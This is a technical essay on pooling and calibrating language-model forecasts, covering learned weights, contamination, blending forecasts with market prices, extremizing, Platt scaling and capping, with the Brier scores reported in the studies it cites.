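Learned weights can also improve a crowd that starts out very bad. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Igor Douven asked fifteen models questions from Manifold without letting them search. He used 160 older questions to fit two pooling rules, a logistic regression that gives each model a weight and a small neural network. He then tested both rules on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

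| Forecast | Brier score on 94 later questions |
|---|---|
| Median of fifteen models | 0.343 |
| Mean of fifteen models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Both learned rules beat every individual model, but every individual model therefore scored worse than 0.264, which is worse than always answering 50%. The logistic regression improved on a constant 50% by only 0.009. Most of its advantage over the mean could come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious.

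A simpler formula that Douven found supports this explanation. It subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and passes the result through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x). The difference always lies between −1 and 1, so the formula's forecasts always lie between about 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243, almost the same as the regression with fifteen weights, but it had an advantage because Douven found it using data that included 48 of the 94 test questions.

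Douven thinks the learned rules benefit from diversity. The regression tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were less like the others', while the size of a model's weight had almost no relation to its accuracy. The correlation between weight and dissimilarity was 0.48, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance with only fifteen models. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative. The theory allows negative weights, but some of these may be noise because 160 questions are few for estimating so many weights.

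The study's evidence on contamination is more convincing. A model is contaminated if its training data include the outcomes it is asked to forecast. Douven compared the average of ten company-hosted models with the average of five small models that he ran locally. On the original 208 questions, many of which resolved before the newer models' training cutoffs, the ten-model average scored 0.254 and the five-model average scored 0.345. On the 94 later questions, they scored 0.312 and 0.340.

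The small models' score barely changed, so the later questions probably weren't much harder. The larger models lost most of their lead, as we'd expect if some of it came from remembered answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right side on 70% of questions that resolved before its cutoff and on 44% of those that resolved later.

Contamination can make a crowd look better at forecasting than it is, because a few models that memorized the answer pull the average toward it. It can also distort learned weights by favoring models that memorized outcomes, which doesn't help with new questions. Douven learned his weights from contaminated questions. He points out that this was a handicap, so weights learned from clean questions might do better.

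### Crowds whose members agree

Three tests on events after the models' training cutoffs give little evidence that plain averaging beats the best model. The most informative is *FORECASTGYM*, a benchmark that Tao, Li and Fan (2026) built from prediction-market questions. Starting in September 2026, they saved search results for 150 open questions every two days. Once the outcomes were known, they gave models the saved results and scored the forecasts on the 144 questions that had resolved. All four models in the crowd came out before the first questions opened, so none could have learned the outcomes in training.

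| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |
| Mean of the four | 0.219 |
| Median of the four | 0.215 |

The four models' scores averaged 0.225, so taking the mean of their forecasts improved the score by about 0.006. This implies that their forecasts typically lay about 8 percentage points from the mean. That much disagreement was enough to offset the weakest model, but not enough for the mean to beat the best one. The median scored 0.002 better than the best model, but a difference that small on 144 questions could easily be chance.

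Comparing a crowd with its best member also slightly favors that member, because we know which one was best only after the questions resolve. A developer who chose Claude Sonnet 5 in advance would have scored 0.025 worse than the mean. Pooling therefore helps protect against choosing the wrong model, even when it doesn't beat the best one.

All four models read results from the same search provider, which probably made their forecasts more alike. When Tao and colleagues gave Gemini results from different providers, its score changed by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. About four in five of the pages came from only one provider. Pooling might help more if the models used different search providers. Tao and colleagues suggest something similar but don't test it.

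Models agree even more closely on football. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models give probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model. This score sums the squared errors for all three outcomes, so the gain would be about half as large on the yes/no scale.

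The seven models averaged about 0.524 on this scale, which puts the crowd at about 0.519. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.506 on its own, but the differences between the crowd and its members were not significant. Some of the agreement among the models may come from betting odds. Their explanations mentioned odds or markets 60 percentage points more often when they could search the web.

The third test used rankings instead of probabilities. In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to compare 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model judged every pair of projects in both orders, and its judgments were combined into a ranking by expected funds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, and no crowd of models or team of people and models did better.

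With only 30 projects, the 95% interval for Gemini's correlation is roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Several other models scored above 0.60, so Gemini may have come first partly by luck. The result is therefore weak evidence against crowds, because again nobody could have been sure in advance which model to choose.

### Adding a market price or a human crowd

A model may gain more new information from people and markets than from another model. In their second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested two ways of using that information. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for forecasts on the same 31 questions, then showed them the median human forecast and let them revise. They noted in the prompt that crowds have a strong record, but that there is a risk of relying on them too much.

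| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the human median | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing it | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of the first forecast and the human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved after they saw the human median, and changed more when they had started further from it. But averaging the model's first forecast with the median worked slightly better than letting the model revise its own forecast. The difference was significant for both models, although the test treated three runs on the same question as independent. This comparison also doesn't show whether the average beat the human median alone, which matters to anyone who already has the human forecast.

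Two later studies made that comparison with market prices and got different results. Alur and colleagues combined the AIA Forecaster with prices on their 1,610 questions from liquid (actively traded) markets. A regression gave the system about a third of the weight and the price about two thirds. The blend scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111, even though the system alone did worse than the market.

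Tao and colleagues blended the mean of their four models with the market price and found no improvement over the market alone, which scored 0.176. The blend scored 0.189 with half the weight on the models and 0.179 with a fifth. They took the one-fifth weight from Halawi and colleagues, who had found that blending their system's forecasts with a human crowd's beat the crowd alone.

The formula for two forecasters helps explain the disagreement. It lets us calculate how far the models' forecasts typically were from the market price, using the scores of the models, the market and the blend.

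| | AIA Forecaster | ForecastGym |
|---|---|---|
| Models' Brier score | 0.126 | 0.219 |
| Market's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.176 |
| Gap between them | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| Average squared difference between forecasts | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Typical difference between forecasts | 21 points | 18 points |

The models disagreed with the market by similar amounts in the two studies, but the gap in accuracy between the models and the market was much larger in ForecastGym. In the AIA study, the squared difference between the system's and the market's forecasts is three times the accuracy gap, so the best weight on the system is one third, which matches the regression result. In ForecastGym, the squared difference is smaller than the gap, so no positive weight on the models would have improved on the market's forecasts for those questions.

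The AIA system may have been better relative to its market. Its agents chose their own searches, while the ForecastGym models read short extracts from queries that another model had planned. For the forecasts furthest behind the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. A system that searches better should therefore deserve more weight.

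Leakage may also explain the AIA result, which comes from a backtest. Tao and colleagues tested for leakage by repeating their searches on 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with filters meant to exclude later pages. On 92% of the questions, the results from one provider, Exa, practically revealed the answer. Gemini scored 0.080 with those results, compared with 0.224 with results saved from the original searches.

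Alur and colleagues found far fewer leaks in their own searches, so leakage was probably a much smaller problem for them. But the blend beat the market by only 0.005, and a few leaked answers on questions the market got badly wrong could produce that gap. ForecastGym avoids most of this risk, but its 144 questions are too few to rule out a small benefit from blending.

A developer who has a market price should therefore start from it and give the model weight only once its record on live questions justifies it. If the developer just puts the price in the prompt, the model determines how much weight the price gets, and may set it badly. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini the price and let it trade, the gap between its forecasts and the market's shrank by about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

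## When does extremizing help?

Extremizing multiplies a forecast's log odds by a factor above 1, which moves the forecast away from 50%. It improves scores when forecasts are too close to 50% and worsens them when forecasts are already too extreme. It has helped the pooled forecasts of a system with good search, but single forecasts from chat models have more often needed a shift toward 50%.

### Why an average can be too cautious

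In 2014 Baron and colleagues gave the two classic reasons for extremizing a crowd's average. One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 95% can be too low by a lot but too high by only five points, so random errors pull forecasts toward 50% on average. Suppose two forecasters misjudge such an event by 1.5 on the log-odds scale, in opposite directions. They say 81% and 99%, which average to 90%. Averaging their log odds instead gives 95%, so changing the pooling rule can remove this distortion without extremizing.

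The other reason is that each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence. If everyone says 60% based on different evidence, someone who had all of it could be much more confident. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) calls this the main justification for extremizing.

How much more confident the combined forecast should be than the individual ones depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows this with two coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds that it was drawn rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. If two forecasters watched the same flip, their combined forecast should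 still be 2/3. If they watched different flips of that coin and both saw heads, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the combined forecast should be 4/5.

The forecasters say 2/3 in both cases, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which answer is right. On the log-odds scale, 4/5 is twice as far from 50% as 2/3, so the correct factor is 2 if the forecasters saw different flips and 1 if they saw the same flip. Ten forecasters who saw heads on ten separate flips would justify a factor of 10, which turns 2/3 into 99.9%.

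Most real cases fall in between. Satopää and colleagues model evidence as a pool of many small pieces, of which each forecaster sees some. Suppose N calibrated forecasters see equal amounts, and any two of them share a fraction λ of what they see. The typical factor is then at least

N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

(They use a scale called the probit, which behaves much like log odds.) For ten forecasters, the formula gives these values.

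| Evidence that any two forecasters share | Minimum typical factor |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 50% | 1.82 |
| 90% | 1.10 |
| All | 1 |

The factor rises above this minimum when the group's combined evidence nearly settles the question. Satopää and colleagues conclude that crowds need more extremizing when they are larger, more expert and more diverse, and less when their members collaborate, share sources or face a harder problem. In their model, slightly extremizing the average is more likely to help than to hurt on any non-trivial problem. On some questions, however, the best adjustment is to make the average less extreme.

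### Ten runs of one model

Ten runs that read the same news have mostly the same evidence, so their agreement adds little confidence. They could still use different evidence in the sense of Satopää and colleagues, who count only what a forecaster actually relies on. One run might base its forecast on a poll and another on a court ruling in the same articles. The agents in the AIA Forecaster also search separately, so they may find different articles.

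The scatter of the runs shows how much this could matter. Suppose each run is calibrated on its own. The outcomes then covary with a run's forecasts exactly as much as those forecasts vary. Averaging the runs reduces the variance but leaves the covariance as it was, so the pooled forecasts have to be stretched away from their overall average by a factor of about

1 + W/S,

where W is the variance of the runs around their mean on each question and S is the variance of the pooled forecasts across questions.

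Averaging ten runs of the AIA Forecaster improved its Brier score by about 0.004 to 0.006, which is the value of W. If its pooled forecasts typically lay 30 percentage points from their overall average, S would be 0.09 and the stretch would be only 5% to 7%, which would move a forecast 20 points from the average by one or two points. But the factor that worked best for this system, 2.27, turns 70% into 87%.

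Averaging probabilities instead of log odds near 0% or 100% doesn't explain such a large factor either. Two runs at 83% and 97% average 90%, and averaging their log odds gives 93%. Extremizing 90% to 93% takes a factor of only 1.15.

So neither classic reason explains much of why the AIA Forecaster needed so much extremizing. The most likely explanation is that its individual runs were already too cautious on these questions. This is indirect evidence for the hedging that Alur and colleagues describe, at least in their system. Fitting the extremizing factor to single runs would test this explanation directly.

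The superforecasters' pooled forecasts also benefit from extremizing, with a best factor of 1.72, but the causes may differ from those for models. The people behind each pooled forecast probably read different things and disagree more than runs of one model do, so much of their factor could come from each person having only part of the evidence.

### When to pull forecasts inward

Extremizing away from 50% can move a forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate is far from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is farther from the base rate, even though it is closer to 50%.

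Suppose two forecasters who know the base rate each see a different sign of rain, and both say 30%. Let L₀ be the log odds of the base rate and L₁ to L_k the log odds of k forecasts. If the signs are independent, given whether it will rain, then

combined log odds = L₁ + … + L_k − (k − 1)L₀.

Every forecast already includes the base rate, so adding k forecasts counts it k times. The last term removes the extra copies. Here the combined forecast is 62%, because two signs of rain are stronger evidence than one. Doubling the log odds of 30%, as in the coin example, would instead give 16%, because it treats both signs of rain as evidence against rain.

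Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues show this with a calculation that can be applied to loans. Two experts start with no idea of a lender's default rate. After seeing n loans, of which d defaulted, each estimates the next loan's chance of default as (d + 1)/(n + 2). The first expert has seen two defaults and says 75%. The second has seen one default and one repayment and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

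If the experts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, so the correct forecast is 4/6, or 66.7%, and the average needs extremizing. If both experts saw one of the loans, that loan must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. Together they then saw three loans, two of which defaulted, so the correct forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The average counted the shared default twice and should move toward 50%.

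A single factor that stretches every forecast away from 50% can't suit all questions equally well, because their base rates differ. Murphy reports that base rates on ForecastBench range from 99% for questions about whether a swimming world record will stand to nearly zero for questions about tenfold jumps in conflict events. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that pooling rules with a base-rate term were more accurate than existing methods in tests on mortgage defaults and defective used cars, where the base rates were 8.5% and 12.3%. Those tests combined three statistical models rather than language models, which can make the same mistake when they read the same article.

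### How extremizing and Platt scaling are related

Log-odds extremizing pools and corrects in one step. If L(p) is the log odds of p, then for K forecasts and a factor d,

L(corrected) = d × (1/K) Σ L(pₖ).

Platt scaling starts from one forecast, which may already be pooled, and applies a slope a and an intercept b:

L(corrected) = a × L(p) + b.

The average in the first formula is the log odds of the forecasts' log-odds mean, so log-odds extremizing is Platt scaling applied to that mean, with a slope of d and no intercept. Alur and colleagues prove this in an appendix. They call their own correction Platt scaling, although their usual version has a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73) and no intercept. Their correction differs from log-odds extremizing only in the forecast it starts from. They chose it because it also works on the single forecast that a supervisor model produces.

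The three runs from earlier gave probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. Their mean is 0.717, which is 0.93 in log odds. Multiplying that by 1.73 gives 1.61, or a probability of 0.833. Averaging the runs in log odds gives a probability of 0.730, which the same multiplication raises to 0.849.

Extremizing a forecast from 0.717 to 0.833 improves its expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 77.5% of the time. This threshold is the midpoint of the two forecasts, because the forecast closer to the true frequency has the better expected score. Extremizing improves the expected score by 0.0135 if the events happen 83.3% of the time, and worsens it by the same amount if they happen 71.7% of the time.

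The table applies the factor √3 to other forecasts. The last column shows how much the expected Brier score improves if the extremized number is exactly right.

| Forecast | After extremizing | Events must happen more often than | Largest gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% | 63.4% | 0.005 |
| 70% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 0.013 |
| 80% | 91.7% | 85.8% | 0.014 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 0.006 |
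| 95% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 0.002 |
| 99% | 99.97% | 99.5% | 0.0001 |

Most of the possible gain from extremizing comes from moderately confident forecasts, because forecasts near 50% barely move and those near certainty have little left to gain. Alur and colleagues found this pattern, with the Brier score improving most for forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Extremizing always worsens a forecast on the wrong side of 50%, so it helps only forecasters who usually pick the right side.

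### The AIA correction experiment

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions. Some corrections had settings fixed in advance. The team fitted others either to the same ForecastBench questions, leaving out each question in turn, or to the older question set that Halawi and colleagues released. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can adjust forecasts at different levels by different amounts but can't reverse their order. The uncorrected forecasts scored 0.1140.

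| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on the older set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the mean | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | not tested | not tested |
| Isotonic regression | not tested | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | not tested | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed factor, √3, improved the score by 0.0064, or nearly 6%, more than averaging ten runs did. Alur and colleagues took the factor from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden instead of fitting it, to avoid tuning the system to the benchmark. Fitting the correction to ForecastBench improved the score by only another 0.0005, so the exact factor seems to matter little once it is roughly right.

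A correction fitted to the older questions kept just over half of the gain, and isotonic regression kept almost none. Isotonic regression fits a staircase, which has many more values to fit than a slope, so it picks up more of the quirks of one question set. The weaker results on new questions are a better guide to what developers can expect when they fit a correction on past tournaments. Alur and colleagues don't report significance tests for the differences in the table, some of which are small enough to be luck.

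The system scored better than the superforecasters only when its forecasts were extremized, and even then its lead was too small to be significant. Without extremizing, it scored slightly worse. To make the comparison fairer, Alur and colleagues also extremized the superforecasters' forecasts. This narrowed the lead, but the system using √3 still scored better, even when the superforecasters' forecasts were extremized by the factor that suited them best.

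Leaked answers would make extremizing look better than it is. If runs contain hints of the outcome but still produce forecasts of only 75%, the forecasted events will happen more than 75% of the time. A larger extremizing factor will then improve the backtest score but be too large for live questions. Leaks seem to have been rare in this experiment, but anyone who chooses a factor from a backtest should check for them.

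### Corrections for other systems

Using forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved its tournament bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions (p = 0.0005). On multiple-choice questions the gain was 0.005. The yes/no gain is two and a half times the gain in the AIA experiment, but it doesn't show that the bots needed extremizing, because Platt scaling can also improve scores through a slope below 1 or an intercept.

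Phan and colleagues (2024) used Platt scaling in a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions that appeared to show a language model beating the human crowd. The model's score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 with the correction, which moved it ahead of the crowd's 0.0952. But nobody had corrected the crowd's pooled forecasts, which are too cautious according to the classic arguments for extremizing. If the correction had helped the crowd as much as it helped the model, the crowd would have scored about 0.089 and stayed ahead.

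The questions may also have given the model an advantage. Phan and colleagues filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter misses some leaks and can also help the model by removing updated pages whose original versions would have misled it. Metaculus notes that an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

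A correction can also treat different kinds of question differently. In April 2026 Murphy described a hierarchical form of Platt scaling with an extra intercept δₛ for each source of questions:

L(corrected) = a × L(p) + b + δₛ.

A penalty on the squares of the δₛ keeps them small unless the data clearly support a difference, which matters for sources with few questions. The extra intercepts let the correction shift forecasts toward yes for one source and toward no for another, which partly addresses the problem of varying base rates. The slope is still the same for every source, though. Murphy reports that the forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics, and correcting both properly would take two slopes. In the final system, a simple numerical method rather than a language model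 makes the DBnomics forecasts, so the underconfidence there may have nothing to do with language models.

The gains were small. Neither kind of scaling clearly helped with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, Murphy measured gains on a 0–100 index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Near a Brier score of 0.09, one point on this index equals a change of about 0.006 in the Brier score. Ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the model saw market prices and 1.48 when it didn't, while the hierarchical form added 0.98 and 1.80. Murphy suggests that the correction helped less with prices because a price already anchors the forecast. These gains may be overstated, because the same question could appear in both the training and test data with different deadlines.

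### A correction that reads the question

Corrections that use only a slope and an intercept change two 70% forecasts from the same source identically, whatever the questions are about. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (May 2026), Dai, Teehan and colleagues trained a small language model to take the question into account. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator takes the question and another model's probability and produces a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities of the event. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve, and its mean, α/(α + β), is the corrected forecast. The full version mixes five such curves.

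The spread of the curve represents the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast. Beta distributions with α = 3, β = 2 and with α = 30, β = 20 both have a mean of 60%, but the second is much narrower. Training on outcomes alone doesn't determine the spread, because the score depends only on the mean. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question. Polymarket doesn't have individual forecasts, so they used the range of prices over time instead.

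They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The uncorrected forecasts were single answers and were overconfident, so the corrections had to move them toward 50%. The table shows Brier scores.

| Model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
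| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.137 |

The simpler methods achieved most of the improvement. For Claude, Platt scaling accounted for 0.017 of the total 0.021. Dai and colleagues used a weaker version of Platt scaling, which multiplies the probability instead of its log odds. That version can't leave well-calibrated forecasts unchanged, so standard Platt scaling might have done better.

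These corrections probably fixed more than overconfidence. Platt scaling raised the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% from 75% to 82% for the smaller Qwen model and from 80% to 83% for Claude. Pulling forecasts toward 50% can't change that share, because it never moves a forecast across 50%. Platt scaling must have moved some across, which means it also corrected a lean toward one answer.

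Reusing a correction for a lean toward yes or no is risky on new questions, because the right amount of correction depends on how often those questions resolve yes. Dai and colleagues applied the same corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Platt scaling worsened the larger Qwen model's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251 and increased its calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148. Isotonic regression also worsened calibration. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator improved the Brier score to 0.228 and reduced the calibration error to 0.059, presumably because it used the text to identify the kind of question.

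That result is the best argument for the more complicated method, but the calibrated forecasts were still far behind the human crowd, which scored 0.061 on the main test. Neither calibration method can make up for missing evidence. Platt scaling can't improve a model's ranking of events by likelihood, and the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator improved it only slightly.

Some models have little left to correct. Platt scaling slightly worsened the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on outcomes, from 0.137 to 0.138, and raised its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.061.

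### Why bots also cap their forecasts

Capping is the opposite of extremizing, but it affects only forecasts near certainty. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, 38% of prize-winners capped their forecasts, including 47% of the top 15 and 29% of the bottom half of the winners. Among winners, capping was the practice most strongly associated with a higher score (a correlation of 0.48), though this may be because careful developers are more likely to cap.

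Capping guards against gross errors such as treating an open question as already resolved or confusing units, which lost one developer 80 points on a single question. Suppose a cap reduces a bot's forecast from 99.9% to 97%. On the logarithmic scale that Metaculus uses to compare bots with Pros, the cap lowers the bot's score by 2.9 points when the bot is right and raises it by 340 when the bot is wrong. The cap therefore improves the bot's average score if the bot is wrong more than once in about 117 such forecasts. Under the Brier score, the bot would have to be wrong more than once in about 65, so capping is more valuable in tournaments with logarithmic scoring.

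A bot can need both a larger slope and a cap because caution and occasional blunders affect different parts of the probability scale. Suppose that on 2% of questions the bot misreads something and its answer is no better than a coin flip. When it is certain an event will happen, the event's chance is then at most 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 99%. On the other 98% of questions, its reasoning may be sound but its probabilities too cautious, so that events it gives 75% happen 85% of the time. A larger slope corrects the 75% forecasts but makes the near-certain ones worse, and a cap can limit that error.

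Tournament results are still a poor guide to how much to extremize, because a contest can reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions about American politics that all depend on an election with even odds. A calibrated forecaster says about 50% on each and scores 0.25. Someone who forecasts as if one candidate were certain to win scores either 0 or 1. This strategy does much worse on average but wins the contest half the time. Excessive extremizing is a milder form of the same bet, so some tournament winners may have extremized too much and been lucky.

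The order matters when a developer both caps and extremizes forecasts. Murphy's system limits each run to between 2% and 98%, then pools and corrects the runs. If five runs all reach 98% and the correction multiplies their log odds by √3, the final forecast is 99.9%, which is above the original limit. Capping last prevents this. With the same factor and a final cap of 97%, every forecast above about 88% becomes 97%, while a forecast of 70% still rises to 81%.
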